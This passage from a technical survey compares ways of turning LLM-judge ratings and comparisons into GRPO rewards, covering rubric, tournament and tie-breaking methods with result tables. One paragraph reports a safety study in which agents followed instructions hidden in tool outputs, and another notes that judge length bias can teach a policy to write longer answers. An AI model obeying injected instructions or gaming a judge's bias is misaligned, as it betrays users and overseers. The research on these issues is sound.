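| Before training | 32.3 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| Trained with plain verdicts | 46.7 | 53.2 | 62.4 |
| Trained with probabilities | 49.8 | 54.7 | 62.5 |

This result is direct evidence that a finer reward from the same judge can produce a better policy under GRPO. The grader was a different model from the judge. Plain verdicts achieved 82% of the improvement on HealthBench, so the extra gain is modest. The paper attributes that gain to fewer ties, but SERPO also uses the probabilities to choose and weight the criteria, so better criteria may account for some of the difference. Each score averages three evaluations of the same trained model, so the scores don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

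### Treating criteria like exam questions

Verdicts can yield a finer score even without probabilities. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions correctly. Each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which describes how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z passes the criterion with probability

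P(pass) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given a prior assumption that quality follows a bell curve around zero.

Suppose two criteria each have a discrimination of 1, one is easy (b = 0) and the other hard (b = 2), and the bell curve has a variance of 1. An answer that passes only the easy criterion gets a reward of 0.43, and one that passes only the hard criterion gets 0.62. A simple count would give them the same reward. Whether the second answer is better depends on the task. If the easy criterion requires sending a patient with chest pain to hospital, most doctors would prefer the first answer. Rubric authors can assign such a criterion more points,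 but this method doesn't use the points. It bases the reward only on what each verdict indicates about general quality.

The method reduced ties, though often not by much. Across twelve combinations of dataset and policy, the number of tied pairs fell by 2% to 58%. With groups of eight answers, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on a set of medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on a set of science prompts. Yazdani and colleagues also report that the share of total reward variance between answers to the same prompt, which is the part GRPO can use, rose from 15.7% to 17.5% on the medical prompts and from 17.6% to 24.1% on the science prompts.

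To test whether the new distinctions were stable, the researchers had the judge, GPT-5.5, give three independent verdicts on each criterion. They compared ordinary points with a version of their method that estimated the difficulties from 48 stored answers per prompt. In the table, "stable order" means that the rewards separated two answers and ranked them the same way when the judge repeated its verdicts.

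| Dataset | Tied pairs: points | Tied pairs: new method | Stable order: points | Stable order: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.5% | 1.7% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| Science | 13.3% | 12.5% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| RaR Science | 60.2% | 46.8% | 25.4% | 34.7% |

On RaR Science, another set of science questions, ties fell by 13.4 percentage points and stable pairs rose by 9.3. In net terms, about 69% of the newly separated pairs kept their order, compared with 64% of the pairs that points had already separated, so the added distinctions were at least as repeatable as the old ones. However, this test doesn't detect errors that the judge repeats. When the researchers simulated a judge whose leniency depended on the answer's length, plain criterion scores preserved the correct advantages slightly better than the new method did.

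With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, training on the new reward raised the average share of criteria satisfied across four datasets from 73.4% to 75.1%. With two other policies, the average was 0.2 percentage points lower in one case and 0.1 higher in the other than with the ordinary reward. Each condition had only one training run. The pattern of gains suggests that giving the criteria different weights probably mattered more than reducing ties. In a version with fixed difficulty estimates, Qwen3.5-4B improved by 2.4 points over ordinary training on the medical prompts, where few pairs had tied to begin with, but by only 0.1 points on RaR Science, where most had.

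### When a small gap is only noise

With any of these methods, a finer score does harm if the differences it adds are meaningless, because GRPO turns even a tiny difference into full-sized advantages. If all eight answers to a prompt score 10, the policy doesn't change. But if seven of them have an expected score of 9.91 and the eighth has 9.90, the eighth gets the largest possible penalty.

On RewardBench, the expected score ordered about 70% of the tied pairs correctly, but the results are less encouraging for the smallest gaps between scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi also rounded the expected scores to whole numbers and checked the pairs that became tied. The accuracy column shows how often the unrounded scores ordered those pairs correctly.

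| Judge and scale | Pairs tied after rounding | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1–9 | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, 1–99 | 3% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1–9 | 26% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1–99 | 7% | 61% |

When two of GPT-4o's expected scores rounded to the same number on the 99-point scale, their order identified the better answer no more reliably than chance. Such pairs were rare on RewardBench, which contrasts good answers with bad ones. They are probably much more common among eight answers from one well-trained policy.

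The noise check from the previous section won't catch this. If the judge doesn't reason, or reasons at a temperature of zero, it gives an answer practically the same expected score every time. The measured noise is then practically zero, so every score difference between answers counts as repeatable, even one caused by the judge's preference for one harmless phrase over another. The broader test, which varies an answer's wording but not its meaning, works better. Score differences between answers should be given no weight if they are smaller than the shifts caused by rewording.

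*TrustJudge* for this purpose treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and recommends a small positive value. Rounding has a similar effect and reduces accuracy only slightly. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o's expected scores ordered 86.7% of RewardBench pairs correctly before rounding and 86.5% after. But two nearly equal scores can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and GRPO then amplifies the difference as before. Dr. GRPO addresses this amplification more directly by not dividing by the standard deviation.

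SERPO and Yazdani et al. both kept the division and still got better policies in their main experiments, so amplified noise did not cancel out the benefit there. Neither started from saturated rewards, though. SERPO's policy began with a HealthBench score of 32 out of 100, and points had separated most of the medical answers on which Yazdani et al. saw their largest gain. When nearly all of a policy's answers get a 10, the real differences between them are smaller, so a larger share of what the finer score adds would be noise.

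## Training experiments in which the judge compares answers

The expected score, repeated ratings and lists of criteria are all ways to extract more information from a judge that reads one answer at a time. They can't help if the problem is reading answers separately. To rate an answer alone, a judge has to apply the same standard across thousands of separate calls. GRPO then discards that standard, because it uses only the differences between answers in a group. A judge that sees competing answers together can look for those differences directly. On fixed sets of answers, comparison often produced a better ranking than separate ratings, though combining pairwise verdicts sometimes produced a worse one. Several research groups have since trained policies on comparisons.

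### A judge that reads the whole group

Yang and colleagues built the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) to supply rewards for translation. It reads the source text and up to four translations in a single call. It writes an analysis of how the translations differ, then a ranking that may contain ties, such as A > B = C, and then a score for each translation. The scores must agree with the ranking.

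GRRM started as Qwen2.5-7B and first learned to imitate comparisons that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for about 18,800 Chinese-English examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the share of pairs it put in the same order as Gemini, where a tie counted as correct only if Gemini had also tied the pair. It also rewarded GRRM for matching the gaps between Gemini's scores. An exact match earned 1, an error of one point 0.6, an error of two points 0.2, and a larger error nothing. If GRRM's scores contradicted its written ranking, the whole reward was zero.

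Rewarding accurate score gaps preserves the difference between a small flaw and a serious one. Gemini gave the three versions of the Afghan headline a 10, a 9 and an 8 when it compared them, while DeepSeek-R1 gave a 1 to the mistranslation that tripled a restaurant discount. With a ranking alone, "political role" and the tripled discount would both count only as losses to a better translation.

The researchers also trained two judges that read each translation alone, both from the same base model. The pointwise judge wrote out its reasoning and a rating, and learned from Gemini's ratings of single translations. The Bradley-Terry model learned from pairs of better and worse translations, but gave each translation a continuous score instead of a written rating. On outside test sets, GRRM put 64% of pairs in the right order, the Bradley-Terry model 62% and the pointwise judge 49%. Random guessing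 scored 40%.

### Translations in the wrong language

The policy was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, first trained on examples of reasoning about Chinese-English translation. Yang and colleagues then trained it on about 150,000 examples in ten languages, with four rollouts per prompt and rewards scaled to between 0 and 0.1. The scaling was meant to make the updates smaller. It would have no effect in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but they had left out that division when they trained GRRM and largely reused those settings for the policy.

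The pointwise judge's rewards rose close to the ceiling early in training, while GRRM's rose more slowly and kept fluctuating well below it. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the pointwise reward saturated while GRRM's stayed informative. But the curves are weaker evidence than they look, because GRRM scores each translation relative to its competitors, so its average need not approach the maximum however good the policy becomes. An average near the ceiling also doesn't show how many groups had tied scores.

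The finished policies' scores are more informative. The next table gives these scores, out of 100, from gpt-oss-120b, which was given a human reference translation. The table includes two existing metrics that the researchers also tried as rewards. CometKiwi takes the source and one translation and returns a continuous score, while BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
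|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 |
| CometKiwi | 88.78 | 84.50 | 75.40 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 |

The policy trained on the pointwise judge's ratings often answered in English when the prompt asked for another language. This does not hurt translation into English, so Chinese-to-English translation improved with every type of reward.

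The collapse from 65.71 to 8.15 more likely happened because the judge rated fluent English above a mediocre translation in the right language than because of ties. A tied group produces no update, so a judge that gave every German translation a 10 would have left the policy's German roughly as it was. Habits learned on prompts that asked for English could still have spread to the other prompts, with no signal to oppose them. A finer scale would reproduce the judge's error, because the answers would still be ranked in the wrong order.

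The Bradley-Terry model supports this reading. Its continuous scores almost never tie, but the policy trained on them also drifted into English. The damage was milder, with scores for the seven other languages barely changing and English-to-Chinese scores on the set of idioms and slang falling from 74.30 to 66.91.

Judging each translation separately isn't enough to explain the failure either, because CometKiwi also does this and its policy improved in every direction. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a policy that translated without reasoning first, the Bradley-Terry model worked nearly as well as GRRM, with scores of 78.21 and 78.88 for the seven other languages. The pointwise judge failed again, with a score of 7.13.

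Some of the pointwise judge's weakness may come from its training data. It learned from Gemini's ratings of single translations, and those ratings crowded at the top of the scale, while GRRM learned from Gemini's comparisons. The experiment didn't include a pointwise judge that writes out its reasoning and is trained on preferences between translations, though such training is possible. *IRPM* (2026) samples several judgments of a preferred answer and several of a rejected one, and trains the judge on the relation between the two sets of scores. Because the experiment lacked such a judge, its results can't separate the effect of the comparison format from the effect of better labels.

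Comparison probably helped with this error, because one English translation is easy to notice beside three German ones. If all four are in English, nothing stands out, so a group judge has to penalize the error while it is still rare.

GRRM's gains also appeared with other graders. On English-to-Chinese idioms and slang, GPT-5.6-Luna scored a GRRM-trained policy at 87.18 and the model before reinforcement learning at 75.09. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored them at 82.10 and 66.71.

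### A knockout tournament

ArenaRL, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed for agents that do tasks such as trip planning, has the judge compare two attempts at a time. It does this because sixteen attempts at planning a trip, each with its own searches and route calculations, are much harder to read in one prompt than four short translations. The judge reads the reasoning, tool calls and final answer of both attempts and scores each one. It then scores them again in the reverse order, and the algorithm adds each attempt's two scores.

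Comparing every pair in a group of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for a group of 16. ArenaRL uses a seeded knockout tournament instead. The policy writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and samples the rest with some randomness. The judge compares each sampled answer with the first one, which takes N − 1 comparisons and gives a provisional order. The highest-placed answer then meets the lowest-placed, the second-highest meets the second-lowest, and so on, and the losers drop out. Finding a winner takes another N − 1 comparisons. Answers rank by the round they reached, with ties broken by their accumulated scores.

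The total is 2(N − 1) comparisons, or 30 for a group of 16. The seeding keeps two strong answers from meeting in the first round, where one of them would otherwise get a low rank through bad luck. The best answer has rank 0, and each answer's reward is

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

so the winner gets 1, the last answer gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between. GRPO's usual normalization follows.

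Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested several formats with groups of eight on Open-Travel, their set of 250 travel-planning requests. Two language models compared each trained agent's answers with stored answers from a strong commercial model.

| Format | Comparisons per group of eight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the first answer only | 7 | 27.8% |
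| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

With 250 requests, the sampling error of each win rate is about three points, so the last three formats are statistically indistinguishable. The seeded tournament did about as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. Increasing the group size raised the win rate much more than changing the format did, from 20.8% with two answers per group to 41.8% with sixteen.

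The gap between ArenaRL and training on pointwise ratings was also large. The next table includes GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the clipping rule to whole answers instead of single tokens. The writing column shows the average score, out of 100, across three benchmarks.

| Training | Open-Travel win rate | Research reports: win rate | Research reports: finished | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
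| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.17 |
| GRPO, pointwise ratings | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.60 |
| GSPO, pointwise ratings | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.03 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.30 |

Most agents ran out of context before finishing a research report, and the win rate counts only finished reports. GRPO's win rate is therefore based on 17 reports.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison format may not explain all of them. The pointwise judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls, and so could reward an efficient search. A pointwise judge that read the whole attempt would have made the comparison fairer. Qwen3-Max also judged the answers during training and was one of the two evaluators on the agent tasks. Human verdicts agreed with the evaluators' in 73.9% of cases, so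 the gains are unlikely to reflect only Qwen3-Max's own preferences.

### The same judge with ratings and comparisons

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with eight rollouts per prompt, and used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. In every run, they gave the judge the same criteria and showed it only the final reports. Some runs used a single rating from 0 to 10, and others used a separate rating for each of five to seven criteria. In the comparative runs, the judge compared either all 28 pairs of reports or only the pairs that met in a knockout tournament with a random draw.

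A report earns one point for each win. In a single tournament of pairs with eight reports, the winner gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semifinalists 1 each, and the other four reports 0. Repeating the tournament with new draws separates the four reports tied at zero. In a second format, the judge picks two winners from each group of four reports, and the tournament ends when two reports are left.

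The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a public set of research tasks. The training judge graded both checkpoints. Qwen3-30B, which was not used in training, regraded the first checkpoint. Of the tournament policies, it regraded only those from groups of four.

| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch | First epoch, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | – | 14.1 |
| One rating, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
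| One rating, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| Rating per criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| Rating per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Rating per criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One tournament, pairs | 42.4 | 50.2 | – |
| Two tournaments, pairs | 51.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Three tournaments, pairs | 52.3 | 47.8 | – |
| Four tournaments, pairs | 46.3 | 55.0 | – |
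| One tournament, groups of four | 48.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 |
| Two tournaments, groups of four | 50.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 |
| Three tournaments, groups of four | 42.6 | 46.0 | 38.7 |
| Four tournaments, groups of four | 49.9 | 50.3 | 43.1 |

The policy trained with GRPO on a single rating lost all its gains in the second epoch. The one trained with Dr. GRPO didn't, perhaps because GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplified noise. But with a rating for each criterion, GRPO did better than Dr. GRPO at both checkpoints. The paper doesn't report how often ratings tied or reached 10, so it can't show that saturation caused the decline.

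GDPO, a pointwise method, normalizes the ratings for each criterion within the group before adding them up, so a criterion on which the reports differ only slightly still affects the result. By the second epoch, the policy trained with GDPO had matched the one trained on all pairs. The judge's separate ratings evidently contained enough information to do this, and the ordinary weighted sum was losing some of it.

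The tournaments look better still, but their scores vary erratically. With pairs, going from two tournaments to three lowered the second-epoch score by five points, and going to four raised it by seven. Each setting had only one training run. The researchers tried ten settings, including two with eight tournaments that the table leaves out. The best scored 55.1 after the second epoch, but the average was 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and all pairs. The other judge regraded four of the tournament policies and ranked them all above every alternative, so the advantage probably isn't just a better fit to the training judge's grading. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the differences were small. Policies trained on ratings scored between 48.2 and 50.6, the policy trained on all pairs scored 51.7, and those trained on tournaments of pairs scored between 51.1 and 52.5.

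A safety experiment also favours comparison by a modest margin. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools without carrying out harmful requests. In one version, the judge compared all six pairs in each group of four attempts. In the other, it labelled each attempt appropriate or inappropriate. When attackers hid instructions in the data that a tool returned, the agent trained on comparisons followed them 33% of the time, versus 44% for the agent trained on labels. The 95% interval from six repeated runs of the comparison version excludes 44%. On several other safety measures, the results of the agent trained on labels fell within the range of those six runs. A two-way label is coarser than a rating from 1 to 10, so this experiment favours comparison more than a test against ordinary ratings would.

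### When the answers are equally good

If a policy's answers to a prompt are equally good, it is correct to rate them all 10 and for GRPO to give them zero advantage. A method that always ranks the answers from first to last can't treat them as equal. In ArenaRL, every group of eight answers gets the same set of rewards, which normalization turns into advantages of ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. The top-ranked answer gets +1.53 whether it is far better than the rest or practically identical to them.

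Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the group's standard deviation, does not help here. Evenly spaced ranks have the same standard deviation in every group, so omitting the division only multiplies all the advantages by a constant. *ArenaFlow* (2026), a later method that divides credit among the steps of an agent's work, starts from the same tournament and ranks, so it has the same property.

A random ranking of equal answers only adds noise. But if the judge is slightly biased toward longer answers, length will decide the ranking of otherwise equal answers, and the policy will learn to write longer ones. When two answers have the same score, ArenaRL's published algorithm advances the second, which in the first round is the lower-seeded one.

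The more often tied scores hide real differences, the less of a forced ranking is false. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested this in a task with a known reward, using two language models as judges. When the stronger judge, Flash, scored each description alone, it gave mostly extreme scores, including 731 nines and 274 zeros, and half the pairs tied. When it ranked a group together, only 2.7% of pairs tied. For both judges, rankings agreed with the true reward more often than scores did. The test counted each tie as half right, so breaking ties at random would not have raised the accuracy, and the rankings must have contained real information. However, real differences are likely to be smaller among eight answers from one well-trained policy than among these descriptions.

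Agarwal and colleagues let the judge declare a tie. In their training log, the share of pairs that the judge called equally good rose from about 50% to 75% and then levelled off. Comparative scoring can therefore lose its training signal too. When all six pairs in a group tie, only the rewards for correct formatting and brevity can still differ, so they alone determine the update.

The developer decides in the prompt whether the judge may declare ties. *AffectOmni* (2026), which trains a model to interpret emotions in images and video, tells the judge to produce a "differentiated ranking" of the group. GRRM allows ties and gives scores whose gaps reflect how much the translations differ in quality, so nearly equal translations produce small updates if the algorithm leaves out the division. This design seems safer when a policy's answers have become very similar, though no experiment has compared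 it with forced ranks on the same task.

### What comparison costs

A group judge like GRRM needs only one call per group, while a pointwise judge needs one per answer. Pairwise methods need more. With 16 answers, ArenaRL makes 30 comparisons, each in both orders, for a total of 60 calls. The judge reads two full attempts in each call, so it does 120 readings, compared with 16 for a pointwise judge.

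The number of calls is a poor predictor of running time, though. In the *Tournament-GRPO* experiments, training took on average 11.5 hours with ratings, 67.8 hours with three tournaments of pairs, and 88.6 hours with all pairs. A single tournament needs seven calls per prompt, compared with the eight listed for ratings, but its run took 59.7 hours. Going from one tournament to four added 21 calls per prompt but only 13.4 hours, so most of the extra time over ratings doesn't come from the number of calls. Some of it may come from waiting, since each round of a tournament can't start until the previous one has finished. Comparison also complicates training across multiple GPUs. *AffectOmni* has to collect all the answers to a prompt from different GPUs in one process before the judge can compare them.

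Group size is more limited when the judge reads all the answers at once. Yang and colleagues trained GRRM on groups of two to four answers and warn that its accuracy may fall on much larger groups, so they used four rollouts per prompt, half as many as most of the other experiments. Tournaments avoid this limit, and ArenaRL's best results came from its largest groups.

Judges also tend to favour answers in certain positions. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, the judge preferred the first attempt about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. They showed each pair once, in random order, which stops the bias from favouring any particular answer but leaves it in the reward as noise. ArenaRL's double comparison removes most of the bias but takes twice as many judge calls. A developer can't do the same for a judge that reads four answers at once, because there are 24 possible orders.

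Rewards from a joint ranking may still be steadier than rewards from separate ratings. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge evaluate the same answers repeatedly and measured how much each answer's reward changed. The average variance was 0.026 with separate ratings and 0.016 with a joint ranking. Shrinking all the rewards would also lower the variance, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included the spread of rewards between answers.

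The last drawback is that the scores no longer show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Yang and colleagues point out that GRRM may give a high score to the best of four bad translations. GRPO ignores the absolute level of ordinary ratings too, which makes this less of a problem. But when all the answers are equally bad, a pointwise judge that gives each of them a 1 produces no update, whereas a forced ranking makes some of them more likely.

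An absolute check before the comparison prevents this. *Prioritizing the Best* ranks only the answers whose final result a verifier has accepted, so a wrong answer can't win by being better argued than other wrong answers. A translation system could use a language detector to reject text in the wrong language. For essays or travel plans, which no such check fully covers, the developer would need a pointwise judge to set a minimum standard. That judge would only have to recognize bad answers, which is easier than telling good ones apart.

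Rank-based rewards have no absolute level, so the average reward in the training log also stops tracking progress. In ArenaRL, it is exactly 0.5 in every group throughout training. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore uses the reward curve only to check that the computation is working, and measures progress on outside benchmarks. Switching from ratings to ranks replaces a curve that flattens near the top with one that is flat from the start, so developers need separate evaluations to tell whether the policy is improving or has only learned to win comparisons.

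## Experiments that change the training algorithm

Comparing answers usually takes more computation than rating them. Keeping the ratings and changing how the training algorithm uses them takes less. The algorithm can discard tied groups, give their answers a nonzero advantage, or replace scores with ranks. Researchers developed most of these methods for mathematics, with right-or-wrong rewards.

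### Replacing tied groups

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, dynamic sampling. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt in a batch, and the algorithm discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. It then draws new prompts and repeats until the batch is full, so that every group in the batch contributes to the update. With an LLM judge, the developer would discard groups whose ratings are all equal.

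Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 answers per prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, with dynamic sampling last. Dynamic sampling raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Training with it also took less time to reach the same accuracy as training without it, because it needed fewer steps. The experiment can't show how much dynamic sampling would help without the other changes.

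Le and colleagues later compared several methods on six mathematics benchmarks, with less favourable results. One method, GRESO, uses a prompt's history to predict whether its answers will tie, and skips prompts that are likely to tie before the policy generates any answers. Another, RL-ZVP, is Le and colleagues' own method and is described below.

| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
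|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | baseline | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling | same | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 3–5 times as many | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| GRESO | same | 29.6% | 35.9% |
| GRESO | 3–5 times as many | 32.4% | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | same | 33.9% | 55.1% |

The 8B model scored almost 15 points lower with dynamic sampling than with GRPO when both used the same number of answers. The model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch at first, so dynamic sampling discarded most of its answers and updated the policy much less often. Such groups of answers provided no training signal under GRPO either, but GRPO took more steps with the rest.

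Other comparisons had mixed results. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling made training use more resources without improving accuracy. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, tested DAPO with all its changes. DAPO's average mathematics score was 0.6 and 1.3 points above GRPO's in their two main experiments, but 0.3 to 1.3 points below it on three other training sets.

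Discarding ties wastes more computation when a language model does the grading, because the judge must rate every answer in a group before the algorithm can discard the group. The remaining groups are also a biased selection. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, because groups of answers to easy and hard problems usually tie. With a judge, dynamic sampling selects prompts whose answers get different ratings. When most answers get a 10, the difference is usually a single lower score, which may be a grading error. The algorithm would discard the restaurant notice, because the version with the correct discount and the version with the tripled discount both got a 10.

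Another way to break ties is to make the answers more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt based on that prompt's history and reports better results on mathematics benchmarks. This could create real differences between answers for a judge to detect, but some would be mistakes that the policy rarely makes at its normal temperature.

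### An advantage based on the policy's uncertainty

Le and colleagues argue that tied groups are worth learning from, since an all-correct group still shows the policy what works. Their method, RL-ZVP, treats untied groups as GRPO does. In a tied group, it gives each token its own advantage, based on the policy's entropy at that point:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that the policy could have written next. H is zero when the policy is certain of the next token, and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. The advantage of token t in a tied group is

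α × H(t) if the answers are right

−α × (H_max − H(t)) if they are wrong

where H_max is the highest entropy in that answer and α is a constant, usually 0.1. In a correct answer, an even choice between two tokens therefore gets an advantage of 0.07, and a token that the policy was certain to write gets none. The idea is that high-entropy tokens are often turning points in the reasoning, so the method rewards them more in correct answers and penalizes them less in wrong ones.

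Average accuracy was higher with RL-ZVP than with GRPO, by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.2 for the larger. The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested the smaller model on three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| Without all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| Without all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 instead of entropy | 46.9% |
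| α = 0.05 | 46.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 48.2% |
| α = 0.3 | 45.8% |

Rewarding every correct answer equally and penalizing every wrong one equally brought almost no gain. Weighting by entropy therefore seems to matter, although this test also changed the size of the advantages, since an advantage of 1 is much larger than most of those it replaced. The gain with entropy weighting also depended on α, disappearing at 0.05 and becoming a loss at 0.3.

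Entropy may not be the best way to decide which tokens should get credit. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on tied groups and found that its own method, which weights tokens by an estimate of how likely they are to be correct, did 3.2% better on average than RL-ZVP.

Le and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and call graded feedback an open challenge. One obstacle is that their formula treats any reward above zero as a success. On a scale from 1 to 10, it would reinforce eight answers that all got a 2. A developer would have to choose a passing score, and would then have to account for how harsh the judge is.

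### Virtual rewards

Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), by He and colleagues, adds invented rewards to a group of answers that all received the same reward. The invented rewards have no answers attached and affect only the group's mean and standard deviation, so the real answers get a nonzero advantage.

The method starts by measuring the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR), the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below one millionth. If the ACR exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training, each tied group receives K virtual rewards. K is G × √ACR, rounded up. If the real rewards all equal some positive r, the virtual ones are

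r × (1 − k/(K + 1)) for k = 1, 2, …, K

which spaces them evenly between 0 and r. If the real rewards are all zero, the virtual ones are small positive numbers.

If a judge gives all eight answers a 10 in a batch where 69% of the groups are tied, K is 7 and the virtual rewards are 8.75, 7.5, 6.25, 5, 3.75, 2.5 and 1.25. The fifteen rewards have a mean of 7.67 and a standard deviation of 3.02, so each real answer gets an advantage of +0.77. That is about twice the +0.38 that a 10 gets when exactly one of the other seven answers scores lower.

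Eight answers that all scored 2 would each get the same +0.77, because the virtual rewards shrink in proportion to the real ones. The virtual rewards therefore add no information. They only set a single amount by which training reinforces every answer in the group.

He and colleagues trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average ACR was 28% to 45% with GRPO and 11% to 18% with AVSPO, a reduction of 58% to 63%. AVSPO also raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 3.7 to 6.1 points over GRPO.

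The cause of the reduction in ties is unclear. If the count includes virtual rewards, ties disappear by construction. If it uses only the real rewards, as the definition implies, the policy's results must have become more varied. But reinforcing every answer in an all-correct group should, if anything, make the next group more uniform.

AVSPO's accuracy gains are also hard to reconcile with the RL-ZVP experiment, in which equal advantages of +1 and −1 barely helped. The GRPO baseline may have been unusually weak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GRPO lowered the 14B model's score from 89.2% to 71.8%. AVSPO lowered it less, to 77.4%. Five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K after AVSPO than before training.

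He and colleagues also propose the ACR as an early warning. Across 245 runs, the average ACR over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy, and runs with a higher ACR tended to have lower accuracy. The runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, each of which can affect both ACR and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm the ties did. The correlation also may not hold for judge ratings. In mathematics, many early ties come from problems that the policy can't solve, while a high ACR with a judge may mean that the policy is already good or that the judge is lenient.

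### Ranks in place of scores

Ranking the answers by their scores removes the size of the gaps between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best answer in a group an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and space the others evenly in between:

A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

For eight answers, the advantages are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. The argument for assigning advantages by rank is that reward models are trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so they are better at ordering answers than at measuring how much they differ in quality.

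Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GOPO and GRPO on tasks without checkable answers, using reward models that return continuous scores. GPT-5 then compared the two methods' outputs after the same number of training steps. For the 8B model, GOPO won 57% of comparisons on summarization and 53% on chat, averaged over eight checkpoints and three temperatures. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

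Part of that speed may come from GOPO's larger advantages. In groups of eight, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, which makes the penalty for moving away from the starting model relatively weaker under GOPO. GOPO's policies did move away faster, so a fairer test would compare policies that had moved equally far.

Niu and colleagues tested a similar method, RLRR, on writing. It gives the best answer a reward of 1 and the worst 0, and spaces the rest evenly between them, as ArenaRL does. They started from a policy that scored 70.90 on WritingBench and trained it on either the scores from two reward models or the ranks of those scores.

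| Source of the reward | Scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, reads one answer at a time | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, reads one answer at a time | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking model, reads four answers together | – | 81.33 |

Converting the same scores into ranks added 0.8 and 1.6 points. Getting the ranks from a model that saw the answers together added another 6.6 points to the better of those results. Changing the source of the reward therefore mattered more than converting the scores, but the ranking model also had different training data, so seeing the answers together may not explain the whole gain.

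None of these rank experiments used whole-number judge ratings. The two pointwise reward models rarely produce ties, and GOPO's formula gives each rank to exactly one answer, with no rule for equal scores. If all eight answers get a 10, the code still has to rank one first and one last, perhaps in the order it received them. Giving tied answers their average rank would avoid this arbitrary ordering, but all eight advantages would then be zero again.

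Average ranks don't solve the problem of the isolated 9 either. Each of the seven 10s would get +0.29 and the 9 would get −2, the same value a 2 would get in its place. The case for ranks is also weaker with a rubric-based judge. Niu and colleagues worry about reward models with unbounded scores, where one extreme value can distort the whole group, but a rating from 1 to 10 is bounded. Ranking also discards the size of the gap between a 2 and a 9, which may contain useful information.

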